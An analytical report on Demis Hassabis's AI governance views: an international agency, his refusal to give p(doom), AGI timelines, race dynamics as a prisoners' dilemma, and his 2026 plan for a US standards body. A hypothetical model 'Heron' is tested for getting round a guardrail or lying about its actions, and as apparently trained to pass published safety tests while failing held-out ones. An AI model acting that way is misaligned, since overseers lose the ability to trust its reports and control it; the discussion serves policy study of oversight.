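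Membership is the other difficulty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and the IAEA inspects them only as far as they volunteer. An AI agency with the same rules could inspect those two countries only with their consent, even though they have the most advanced AI and it would most need to inspect them.

Ho and colleagues suggested that governments could persuade countries to join by refusing to import AI from those without a certificate, just as they already close their airspace to flights from places that fail international aviation standards. That could work on a country that wants to export AI, but it would have less effect on military projects, where each side might expect the other to cheat and might treat an inspector as a spy. Ho and colleagues noted that negotiators had struggled to agree on inspections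 for chemical weapons and had failed to agree on them for biological weapons. Biology is the more worrying parallel, because the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon, and an inspector may not be able to tell which.

The agency that Hassabis described to Stebbings would avoid some of these problems by doing less, since testing a model that a company has handed over is much easier than searching for one that a government has hidden. Companies that want customers have a good reason to seek a Kitemark, but secret projects and labs that keep their best models for their own use do not. The scheme could therefore raise standards for products on sale but miss the projects that an agency like the IAEA is meant to find.

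The "technical UN" is the vaguest of the proposals. Presumably it would decide how the world uses AGI once someone has built it, since the other bodies would already handle research and inspection. Deciding who gets the system, and for what, is political even if the body is called technical. In the existing UN, the United States and China can each veto Security Council decisions.

### Hassabis's doubts about agreement

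Hassabis often says that governments are unlikely to cooperate. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, he said that rules for AI only work if most countries agree to them. "It seems to be very difficult for the world to do," he added, citing climate change as an example, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. He had no specific plan for getting countries to cooperate, and said only that companies, academics and civil society would have to take part as well as governments, "hopefully, in time".

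The Paris summit supported his point. Fifty-eight countries, including China, France and India, signed a statement calling for closer coordination on AI, but the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the American vice president, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Critics had already complained that the text contained nothing enforceable, so the two governments were rejecting a document that would have bound them to very little, and to far less than an inspection agency would. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, concluded that the meeting had exposed deep divisions in international AI governance.

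Four months later, at the SXSW festival in London, Hassabis said that any meaningful rules needed international cooperation because the technology crosses every border. Unfortunately, he said, this looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", as AFP's *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025) reports. In 2026 he told Stebbings it was "sort of crazy" that the most consequential technology in history was arriving in such a fragmented world. By then he was asking for minimum standards.

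Hassabis has also backed plans that don't depend on Washington and Beijing agreeing. A cynic could otherwise say that he had taken a comfortable position for the head of an AI company, since a plan that needs both governments won't interfere with Google's business any time soon. He and Amodei called for a US-led coalition at the G7, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*, and in July 2026 he proposed an American standards body that one government could set up without waiting for the rest. He described it as a "starting point" for international standards. This is more practical than a world agency and consistent with taking his own doubts seriously, but it gives up much of what made the earlier proposals international. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that it is unclear why China would follow an American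 body's rules.

### What Google has contributed

Google's known contributions to an international body appear to be research and discussion. Its employees helped write the 2023 paper, whose acknowledgements thank Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, so the ideas had reached senior people in the company. Sébastien Krier, a policy researcher at Google DeepMind, is among the people named at the front of CFG's European plan. Google DeepMind has also promised to let selected outside researchers examine its models for safety. Chatham House doubts that such voluntary promises mean much without a law behind them.

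In May 2026 Hassabis said he was also discussing possible safety measures with the leaders of other top labs, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). By August he had taken his oversight plan to other lab leaders and to people in government, as Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026) reports. An international body may have to start with such talks, because the labs own most of what it would need. But the talks do not commit Google to giving such a body any money, chips or models. Even without a treaty, the company could offer some computing power to an international safety laboratory on the condition that its rivals did the same.

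## The probabilities they give and refuse to give

Hassabis and Ibrahim both say the chance of an AI catastrophe is above zero but refuse to put a figure on it. Legg gave a very wide range in 2011 and does not seem to have offered a figure in public since. Yet Hassabis and Legg readily estimate when AGI will arrive.

### Their answers

Hassabis gave his fullest answer in July 2025, when the podcast host Lex Fridman asked for his p(doom), which Fridman explained as the probability that human civilization destroys itself. Hassabis replied that he didn't have a number, because one "would imply a level of precision that is not there", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He called p(doom) a slightly ridiculous notion and said he didn't know how other people got their figures. He would say only that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible",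 which he found sobering in itself. He said nobody knows what these systems will be able to do, how fast they will take off or how controllable they will be.

Fridman had asked about the collapse of civilization, which is broader than extinction because millions of people could survive it. It could also result from a nuclear war that had nothing to do with AI, but Hassabis answered as if the question were about AI.

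On 4 December 2025 Hassabis discussed p(doom) again, on stage in San Francisco with Axios co-founder Mike Allen. He called it "non-zero" and dismissed precise percentages as "nonsense because no one knows", according to a summary of the conversation, TeamDay's *How Demis Hassabis Sees the Path to AGI*. He added that a non-zero risk demands "significant resources and attention". It is harder to tell which event he meant this time, because p(doom) has no fixed meaning. He was more specific about a smaller disaster. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) reports that he told Allen cyberattacks on energy and water systems were "probably almost already happening now".

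Ibrahim's answer in August 2026 was about human extinction, the narrowest of these events. She told Royle "It's not zero" and "anything beyond that is just me guessing". She attributed this answer to being an engineer. She still thought it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk.

Legg's range comes from a 2011 interview on the blogging site LessWrong, when DeepMind was about a year old and not yet owned by Google. The interviewer asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction, so Legg's answer assumed that developers had already made serious mistakes. He said it depended on definitions. He thought humanity would probably die out eventually, with technology playing some part, but that this might take a million years. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He also called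 AI his number one risk for the century, narrowly ahead of an engineered pathogen.

That answer is 15 years old and shouldn't be treated as Legg's current view. He has kept thinking about the subject, and according to TIME's profile, he would often raise the risks of AGI with people applying to work at DeepMind to see how they reacted. But in July 2026 Soares described experts as still divided between two figures that almost exactly match the ends of Legg's old range, so 15 years of research have apparently not narrowed the disagreement much.

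### What "non-zero" leaves open

Probabilities of 0.01% and 10% are both non-zero. With eight billion people alive, a 0.01% chance of extinction means 800,000 expected deaths, and a 10% chance means 800 million. These figures are averages over extinction and survival, weighted by how likely each is, and they allow a comparison with more familiar dangers. Road accidents kill more than 800,000 people every year, while 800 million is more than the population of Europe.

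Hinton's 10% to 20% would mean 800 million to 1.6 billion expected deaths. Amodei's 25% cannot be converted into expected deaths because it was not specifically about extinction.

The size of the risk matters for deciding what to do. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who says he is far too uncertain to push any particular view of the risk, calculates that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation, which he thinks is clearly worth the effort (Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*). But if the whole risk is only 0.01%, even eliminating it would save only a tenth as many lives. A reader who knows only that Hassabis thinks the risk is above zero can't tell whether he believes it is that small.

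"Non-negligible" is slightly more informative, but people differ widely on what probability counts as negligible. Many would ignore a 0.01% chance of losing their luggage. Few would fly if every flight had a 0.01% chance of crashing, since at roughly 100,000 flights a day that would mean about ten crashes daily.

### Would a number be false precision?

Hassabis has a good case against giving a single figure. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. He was responding to Hubinger's estimate of over 10%, which he thinks most non-technical people will take for an expert estimate because of Hubinger's job. Shendruk (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, that the percentage adds authority to a claim with no data behind it.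 Hinton more or less agrees, though he gives a figure. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

The spread of estimates also supports Hassabis. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given an estimate of 99.99%. LeCun thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In October 2026, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). If trained people looking at much the same evidence can give estimates from a very small chance to near certainty, their numbers mostly reflect their own judgment.

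Nobody can check the numbers afterwards, either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, found that many expert predictions are too vague to be proved wrong. He proposed tying each one to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting for the result. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" as a way to test a prediction that everyone will be dead.

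Harford also objects that even an accurate figure might not help much. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but didn't think about whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, Hassabis could know that the risk was exactly 7% and still not know whether to spend his money on keeping models away from bad actors or on keeping them under control.

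These arguments are strong against a single figure such as "7%" but much weaker against "somewhere between 1% and 20%", because a wide range doesn't claim precision. When Legg said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", he was honest about how little he knew but still ruled out 0.01%, at least if developers did the job badly. A journalist may quote only the top of a range, but Hassabis faces the risk of selective quotation in any interview.

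Someone can also be very unsure of a probability and still act on it. Suppose Hassabis thought that 0.01% and 10% were equally plausible. The average is about 5%, which means 400 million expected deaths, and nearly all of that comes from the higher figure. Being this uncertain is therefore a reason to treat the risk as large. But the average can mislead on its own. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates gave a best estimate of about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. He asked readers to look at the full spread of his results because averages are misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

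A lower bound would be enough for some purposes. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* holds that precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, we will develop technology we can't be confident humanity would survive. Hassabis would only have to say whether he thinks the chance is above or below 1%. His term "non-negligible" suggests he thinks it is above, but he hasn't said so.

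Hassabis presumably has an upper bound as well. He told Fridman that he would be really worried for humanity, given climate change, aging and scarce resources, if something like AI were not on the way. He was comparing the danger of building AI with the danger of going without it, which requires a rough idea of how big each one is. If he thought AI had a 90% chance of ending civilization, he would surely not be building it. So he probably has a range in mind, even if it's vague and he would rather not defend it in public.

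Tetlock is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems estimate the chances of disasters of various sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People can observe whether the smaller disasters happen, which may help them assess the larger ones. Harford reports that the project's forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Hassabis could answer an easier question, such as how likely an AI-assisted attack is to cut off a city's water for a week. That would suit his stated preference for using the scientific method to define the risks more precisely.

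### When they expect AGI

Hassabis is much more willing to give dates. At the Axios event he said that AGI was five to ten years away and would probably require one or two more big breakthroughs. In Davos the following month, when the moderator reminded him that a year earlier he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline" (Digital Watch, *The Day After AGI*, 2026). The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 lists shorter forecasts from April and June (*从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, 2026). By October he had told the Wall Street Journal "I'm updating nearer and nearer" (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). Legg gave his latest estimate on 25 November, as Digg reported that month.

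| Date | Speaker | Milestone | Forecast | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Hassabis | AGI | 5 to 10 years | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | AGI | 50% by the end of the decade | Even odds by 2030 |
| April 2026 | Hassabis | AGI | Very likely within 5 years | By spring 2031 |
| June 2026 | Hassabis | AGI | 3 to 5 years, give or take a year | Mid-2029 to mid-2031, give or take a year |
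| October 2026 | Hassabis | AGI | 2 to 3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| November 2026 | Legg | Minimal AGI | Provisionally 65% before 2028 | Probably by the end of 2027 |

These forecasts are less precise than they look. "Five to ten years" from December 2025 begins in late 2030, and the January forecast already gives AGI an even chance of arriving by about then. Of Hassabis's forecasts, only the January one includes a percentage, and Kanchwala notes that outlets disagree about what his earlier estimates were. Still, his forecasts have clearly moved earlier, with the middle of his range shifting from 2033 to 2029 in less than a year.

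Legg has changed his mind much less. In the 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. TIME reports that the 2028 prediction was several years old by then. According to The Decoder, he later gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after that. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027 and his estimate of the gap hasn't changed, full AGI would arrive between late 2030 and late 2033. Hassabis, whose definition of AGI is close to Legg's full AGI, now expects it at least a year sooner.

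AGI has never happened before, so the complaint about false precision should also apply to forecasts of its date. But people will be around to check a predicted date, and Hassabis has already proposed a test for AGI, the one about general relativity. He also has evidence to reason from. In Davos he explained that coding and mathematics were easier to automate because people can verify the output, while a prediction in chemistry or physics may need a slow experiment.

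Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress and found that AI researchers and even forecasters with excellent records on world events had expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Applying that ratio to longer periods is a guess, but it would turn Hassabis's two to three years into two to nine years.

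### A date without a risk

Hassabis can therefore reasonably be more specific about dates than about the probability of catastrophe, but his views on the two are connected. He expects things to go well if there is enough time, and he told Fridman that the field probably needed ten times more effort on understanding and addressing the risks as AGI got closer. Since then he has cut his estimate of the time left by more than half. Unless safety research has sped up just as much, his reasoning implies that the risk has gone up. Calling the risk "non-zero" doesn't show this, because that would be equally true if the risk had risen or fallen tenfold.

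His views on regulation also depend on the missing probability. In the October interview he said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" and argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better. That may well be right if the risk is 0.01%, but it is much harder to accept if the risk is 10% and AGI is two or three years away, because the world might not get a chance to correct the mistake of waiting.

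Ibrahim is more consistent than Hassabis, who thinks he can predict part of what the future will look like. She won't put odds on extinction, and she also rejects Elon Musk's prediction that money will not matter by 2036. She told Royle, "I don't think we can really predict what a future state looks like."

The imbalance makes commercial sense, whether or not that influences Hassabis. A date for AGI attracts investors and researchers, while a probability of extinction makes people ask why the company is still going. Axios compared Hubinger's estimate to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. AI researchers may use a 10% figure just to express enormous uncertainty, but the public hears it as a safety warning. Hassabis may be right that any number he gave would cause more alarm than understanding.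 He could still say, without giving a number, whether he thinks the risk is higher or lower than when he spoke to Fridman.

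## Warnings about racing and the conditional pause

Hassabis expects AI to go well if there is enough time, and he blames competition for using up that time. Since before ChatGPT came out, he has warned about race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster and with less care because rivals will not wait. But his account of who is responsible has changed a good deal.

### From careless rivals to a shared trap

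Demis Hassabis gave the earliest warning in TIME's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023), published that January, where he advised against moving fast and breaking things. He said AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage civilization, and he urged his competitors to be more careful. DeepMind was itself cautious about releasing products at the time. It had no public chatbot and was considering a private test of one called Sparrow, which it had held back to add features such as citing sources.

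By February 2025 his lab was making Gemini and competing directly with ChatGPT. He told Axios at the Paris summit, in the reporter's paraphrase, that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He was now worried about countries as well as careless companies, and an appeal for caution was no longer enough. He said rules had to be international because "otherwise you'll get nations competing".

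VentureBeat quotes Hassabis as telling the CBS program *60 Minutes* in 2025 that the race for dominance could become "a race to the bottom for safety". The wording may not be his, because CBS News raises a similar concern in its own account of the interview but doesn't attribute it to him.

In June 2025 Hassabis sounded calmer. "I don't think today's systems are posing any sort of existential risk," he told Steven Levy of WIRED. Windows Central's *Google's DeepMind CEO lists 2 AGI existential risks to society* reported this under a headline saying that today's systems don't warrant a pause. Hassabis doesn't mention a pause in the remarks it quotes, though the inference is natural. He was also talking only about the models of mid-2025. But he thinks international agreement is very slow to reach, so governments that wait for a dangerous model before negotiating will probably be too late.

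By January 2026, Hassabis was openly wishing for slower progress. With memory chip shortages holding the industry back, he said "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast", according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. At Davos that month, he shared a stage with Amodei and suggested a "slightly slower pace" than even his own forecasts implied, so that society could prepare. He added that this would require coordination, which was hard, according to Digital Watch's transcript.

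Hassabis gave his fullest account of the race at Stanford, in the conversation that McDowell published in June 2026. He said the labs were in a "prisoners' dilemma" because making a product safer takes longer than just releasing it, so "a defector has some advantage" and the result is a race to the bottom. He described a "double race", in which companies fight for survival while the United States and China also compete. He wanted this to change urgently, and thought governments would have to be involved.

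Over three and a half years, Hassabis went from attributing the danger to reckless people to attributing it to a race that traps careful labs too, including his own. The later account is probably more accurate, but it is also more comfortable for him because it puts little blame on anyone. He asked for more caution throughout these interviews but did not offer in any of them to slow down alone.

### The answer at Davos

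Emily Chang interviewed Hassabis for Bloomberg on 20 January 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). She mentioned people who want a pause so that regulation and society can catch up, and asked whether he would "advocate for that" in "a perfect world" where he knew that every other company and every country would pause.

Hassabis said "I think so" and described the CERN-like collaboration he had always hoped for. He then added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards (*Hassabis on the future of AI*).

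This commits him to the view that a pause would be good if everybody joined it. He had not gone that far in 2023, when he refused to sign the open letter calling for one. Chang asked about a pause that everybody joined, so his main objection, that only the signatories would stop, no longer applied. His other objection, that chips would improve during a pause, still did. He didn't raise it, so he may have come to think it mattered less.

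The answer doesn't commit Google to anything. Hassabis spoke for himself, and Pichai had declined in 2023 to promise a pause. Neither Chang nor Hassabis said how long the pause would last, which models it would cover or how anyone would know that the others had stopped. They also didn't discuss a much likelier case, in which most of the leading labs agree and one or two refuse.

In September 2025 the activist Michaël Trazzi had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices, asking Hassabis to state publicly that the lab would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Hassabis's later answer to Chang was weaker than the promise Trazzi wanted. He said he would advocate a pause, not that the lab would carry one out, and his condition included every country as well as every company.

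Elsewhere in the interview he praised Google for learning to ship products very fast, and said 100-hour weeks were the norm at the frontier. Chang also asked what would happen if AGI arrived around 2030 and the rules weren't ready. He hoped the leading labs would then cooperate on safety and security, as he said Google DeepMind already did with Anthropic. This is more practical than a worldwide pause because it doesn't need the Chinese government's consent, but labs can share safety methods while still racing.

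### Why two labs race

The prisoners' dilemma is a standard example in game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect each other. Suppose only two labs exist, and each must race or slow down without knowing the other's choice. The numbers show how good each lab considers the outcome, counting money, influence and safety together.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
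| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If Lab B slows down, Lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Lab A does better by racing whatever Lab B does. The same is true for Lab B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Labs can end up racing just by acting in their own interest, even if none of them is reckless and all their leaders worry about catastrophe.

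A binding deal solves the problem, but promises don't, because a lab that expects its rival to keep a promise gains by breaking its own. Suppose both labs sign a contract under which a lab that races loses 2 points. Racing against a rival that slows down now brings 2 points instead of 4, which is worse than the 3 from slowing down. Racing against a rival that also races brings minus 1, which is worse than the 0 from slowing down. Both labs therefore slow down, and both have good reason to sign, since each ends up with 3 points instead of the 1 it would get without the contract.

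The contract only works if somebody can catch cheats. If inspectors catch half of them, a cheat loses 1 point on average from the 2-point penalty, which exactly cancels the gain from racing alone, so the penalty has to be larger than 2. If inspectors catch only one in ten, it has to be larger than 10, which may be more than any court or government could impose.

Good verification can also deter cheating without a penalty, because a lab that catches its rival can start racing again. Suppose the two labs agree to slow down for 12 months and earn the points in the table every month. An honest lab gets 36 points over the year. A lab that cheats from the start and races alone for one month gets 4 points, then 1 point a month for the other 11, for a total of 15. If its rival takes nine months to notice, the cheater gets 39, more than it would by being honest. The break-even point is eight months.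 But cheating in the last month earns more than honesty even if the rival notices quickly, because no time remains to respond, so a pause with a fixed end date still needs some penalty.

If the table describes the AI industry correctly, Hassabis is right to make his support for a pause conditional. A lab that slows down without a way to check on its rivals may well end up with 0. He should then ask mainly for inspection, because a promise from every company and country would be worth little without it.

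A pause is harder to enforce when more labs are involved. In April 2026 Hassabis said "we're only one actor in this now", and counted five or six other leaders as well as the Chinese labs, according to Fortune (2026). Inspectors would have to watch all of them, and one lab cheating undetected could be enough to restart the race.

### Testing the argument

In the table, the worst outcome for a lab is losing the race. Hassabis warns of something worse, which would also harm the lab that caused it. Suppose each lab that races adds enough danger to lower both labs' payoffs by 2 points. A lab that races alone now gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by slowing down. If both race, each gets minus 3, while a lab that slows down as its rival races gets minus 2. Each lab therefore does better by slowing down whatever its rival does, even without a treaty.

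The result reverses once the added danger lowers each lab's payoff by more than 1 point. Anyone who calls the race a prisoners' dilemma therefore assumes that the danger from their own racing is small compared with what they gain by it. Hassabis may believe this. He may also think that having a careful lab in the lead makes everybody safer, in which case Google's racing would reduce the danger. But he hasn't given a probability of catastrophe, so it is hard to tell whether Google is in the dilemma he describes.

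Real labs can also choose how much to slow down. One with a six-month lead could spend two months on extra tests and still be ahead. Hassabis told Chang that the best Chinese companies might be only six months behind and had not yet shown they could innovate beyond the frontier. If he was right, the Western labs could together slow down by a few months and stay ahead. Amodei went further at Davos, saying that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work out".

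The leads among the Western labs are smaller, so a lab that delayed alone could quickly lose its place. A few months is also far less than Hassabis wants. He told the interviewer Cleo Abram in April 2026 that, in his ideal world, careful scientific work on AGI might take a decade or two longer. Still, Google can probably withstand a delay better than most of its rivals can. At Stanford, he called the race "pretty life or death" for the companies, but he had boasted to Chang that only Google had everything from its own chips to products with billions of users. A startup that depends on investors' money is in much more danger from a bad quarter.

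Google also helps create the competitive pressure it is under. ChatGPT set off a "code red" at Google, an emergency effort to catch up. Three years later, Google's release of Gemini 3 led OpenAI to declare a code red of its own.

DeepMind faced a small version of this problem in early 2022. Its Chinchilla research showed that developers were training many leading models inefficiently, and explained how to get more capability from the same computing power. Hassabis told TIME that an internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing it would be unethical, since less scrupulous firms could use it to release stronger models without firm guardrails. DeepMind published it anyway, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". That may well have been true, but a lab can say much the same about almost any discovery, and publishing it helps rivals learn it sooner.

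A simpler weakness of the Davos answer is that Hassabis risked nothing by giving it. AI safety advocates gave him an "online ovation", Robert Wright wrote in the newsletter that *Hassabis on the future of AI* reprints, but Wright thought it was "a pretty easy thing to say" because nobody expects all the other players to agree soon. He is right, but the answer may still be worth something. If the head of every major lab said the same in public, governments would know that the companies were unlikely to jointly oppose a deal, and each leader would find it harder to back out later.

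Hassabis could commit himself further, and so make his support for a pause more convincing, without pausing first. He could say what proof he would accept that other labs had paused, or let inspectors test their methods in Google's data centers. When Chang asked why people should trust AI companies, Hassabis said they should "judge these companies by their actions", but a conditional promise gives them no action to judge until someone meets the condition.

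### Excuse or realism

Zanny Minton Beddoes, who moderated the Davos panel, made the critics' case. When Amodei said he wished he could slow down to Hassabis's timeline, she replied, "Well, you could just slow down." He answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. At the end, when Hassabis agreed that it would be better for the world if AGI took longer, she told the two men that they could do something about that.

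Hassabis's record gives some basis for suspecting that he yields under pressure. Perrigo (2025), in *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame*, points to the lapsed ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology. Perrigo asks what Hassabis might give up when AGI is close if he couldn't keep that ban in place when AGI was still far off.

Hassabis defended the military decision and the race in much the same way, by citing circumstances he did not choose. This kind of argument can justify nearly anything, since there will always be a rival or an enemy who won't wait. That is a reason to examine it closely each time, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about AI.

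In an interview that Versolexis transcribed, Hassabis told Abram that he had once imagined considering each step philosophically and carefully, but was now in a "ferocious commercial pressure race." "We have to deal with the world as we find it," he said. For him, this means building frontier models while being as responsible as possible about releasing them. On this view, leaving the race would not end it, and Google DeepMind would lose its influence over how others run it.

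Yudkowsky, one of Hassabis's harshest critics, agrees with him that a few volunteers can't stop the race. He, too, refused to sign the 2023 letter, because he thought that only a government ban on frontier development could save humanity. Hassabis has instead kept building and asked for standards. Pointing to the race is therefore a poor defense for a lab leader who doesn't also press governments to end it.

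His argument that competition forces labs to move fast is also weaker because he sees advantages in speed. He told Abram that science moves faster, and that the public gets tools only three to six months behind those in the labs. People can get used to AI in steps instead of facing AGI as a sudden shock, and millions of users find problems that a company's own testers would miss. These are reasonable points, and they suggest he wouldn't want to undo every fast release even if he could. But relying on users to find problems works much better for a chatbot that invents facts, which a company can correct afterwards, than for one that can help make a pathogen.

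The realists have the better argument about a complete stop, since Google would lose its position and the other labs would carry on, but their argument is weaker against an extra month of testing or a delayed launch, which a rich company near the front can survive. At Stanford, Hassabis was still looking for a way to change the incentives. He said rules for AI had to be light and quick to adapt, because anything written two years earlier would already be "ancient history". He said he had some ideas about how to do that and would probably talk about them later in the year.

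## The July 2026 plan for a US standards body

In an essay dated 14 July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States create a standards body to test frontier models before their release. Testing would at first be voluntary for the labs and later be required for deploying models in the country. He signed the essay as co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind. The proposal is his most detailed on policy since he signed the extinction statement, and the first that both his rivals and the White House took up.

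### The diagnosis

Hassabis wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away", and that its impact might be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He said that frontier models already cause problems for cybersecurity, that nuclear and biological threats may soon follow, and that after that people will need safeguards to keep control of systems that improve themselves.

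He was confident that people could deal with the technical risks, but "only if we give ourselves the time and space", which he said the field and society were not doing. He blamed a commercial and geopolitical race in which the technology was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. Much of this repeats what he had said at Davos and Stanford. But he never mentions extinction or catastrophe in the essay, so a reader who hadn't seen the 2023 statement could think he was mainly worried about hacking.

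Hassabis had been briefing officials and other lab leaders for months when events in Washington gave him an opening. In June the Trump administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, with an overnight export-control order. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. He told Axios that the crackdown on Anthropic was "a bit of a wake-up call". By July the labs could no longer expect Washington to leave them alone, and without a regular procedure they could realistically expect more orders at short notice. That makes it less surprising that they liked Hassabis's plan.

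### How the body would work

Hassabis models the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses the people who sell securities, monitors markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes. FINRA's members fund it through fees, and its authority comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees financial markets and in effect delegates supervision of brokers to FINRA.

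The AI version would also have federal oversight and get most of its money from industry. Hassabis argued that it would need a lot of money to hire first-rate engineers and pay for the computing power for large-scale testing. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios that independent members would form a majority, and suggested Turing Award winners. He did not say who would appoint them.

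The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. Any model above the thresholds would count as a frontier model, and its maker as a frontier lab, regardless of country or whether the model was open. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. Other rules have set thresholds on the computing power used in training, which misses small models that are unusually capable. Benchmarks would catch these models, but only after someone runs them, and a lab that didn't want to be classified as frontier could avoid showing what its model can do. Hassabis hopes that labs will want the label because it carries prestige.

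Frontier labs would be encouraged to publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and limits. They would also be expected to maintain strong cybersecurity, vet key staff and pay for safety research.

At first, labs would voluntarily share each frontier model "up to 30 days before release". This sets a maximum but no minimum, so a lab could technically comply by sharing its model the day before launch. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, described the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stricter rule.

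This stage also resembled existing policy. President Trump had signed an order on 2 June creating a voluntary framework for frontier models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). The framework had a 30-day review window and gave the government no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The next, more ambitious stage of Hassabis's plan would require frontier models to pass the tests before deployment in the US market, once the tests had proved "effective and robust".

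The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk abilities. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help where national security was involved. Testers would check AI agents for deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. They would also check that models reason in words people can read and that AI-generated images carry a digital watermark.

The body would update the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter. It would consult the labs when developing the early ones, but Hassabis wanted it to eventually write "held-out" tests that the labs had never seen. A lab that knows the questions can train a model to answer them, on purpose or by accident, without making it safer.

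Finally, if the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs.

### One model's path through the system

Suppose a lab finishes training a model called Heron in April, Heron scores above the thresholds, and the lab plans to launch it on 1 October. The lab's engineers use Heron all summer to write code and help build its successor, and the plan doesn't require them to tell anyone.

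On 1 September the lab sends Heron to the standards body. Testers measure how well it can break into computers. Specialists at a national laboratory check whether it could guide a novice through making a pathogen. In another test, a guardrail blocks the quickest way to finish a task, and the testers watch whether Heron accepts the restriction, looks for a way around it or lies about what it did. Heron refuses 95% of dangerous requests on a published test but only 70% on a held-out one, so the lab has probably trained it to do well on the published version.

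The testers decide that Heron gives too much help with pathogens. During the voluntary stage, they can tell the lab, which can then fix Heron, delay it, or launch it on 1 October anyway. Once a pass is compulsory, the lab can't launch Heron in the United States until it has solved the problem. It could apparently still sell Heron in Europe and keep using it in its own offices. If the lab published Heron's weights abroad, Americans could download them even if Heron was barred from the US market.

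If Heron passes and a user then finds a way around its refusals in November, the lab is meant to work with the body on a fix. That is practical while Heron runs on the lab's own servers, but not for copies that people have already downloaded.

### What Hassabis left out

Hassabis gives the slowdown half a sentence, saying it would happen "if deemed necessary". He doesn't say who would decide, on what evidence, for how long, or what would happen to a lab that refused. A slowdown would depend on these details because each lab would have a reason to cheat. The body would also struggle to catch cheating, because its staff would examine finished models, but a slowdown has to cover training, and his plan gives them no right to inspect data centers.

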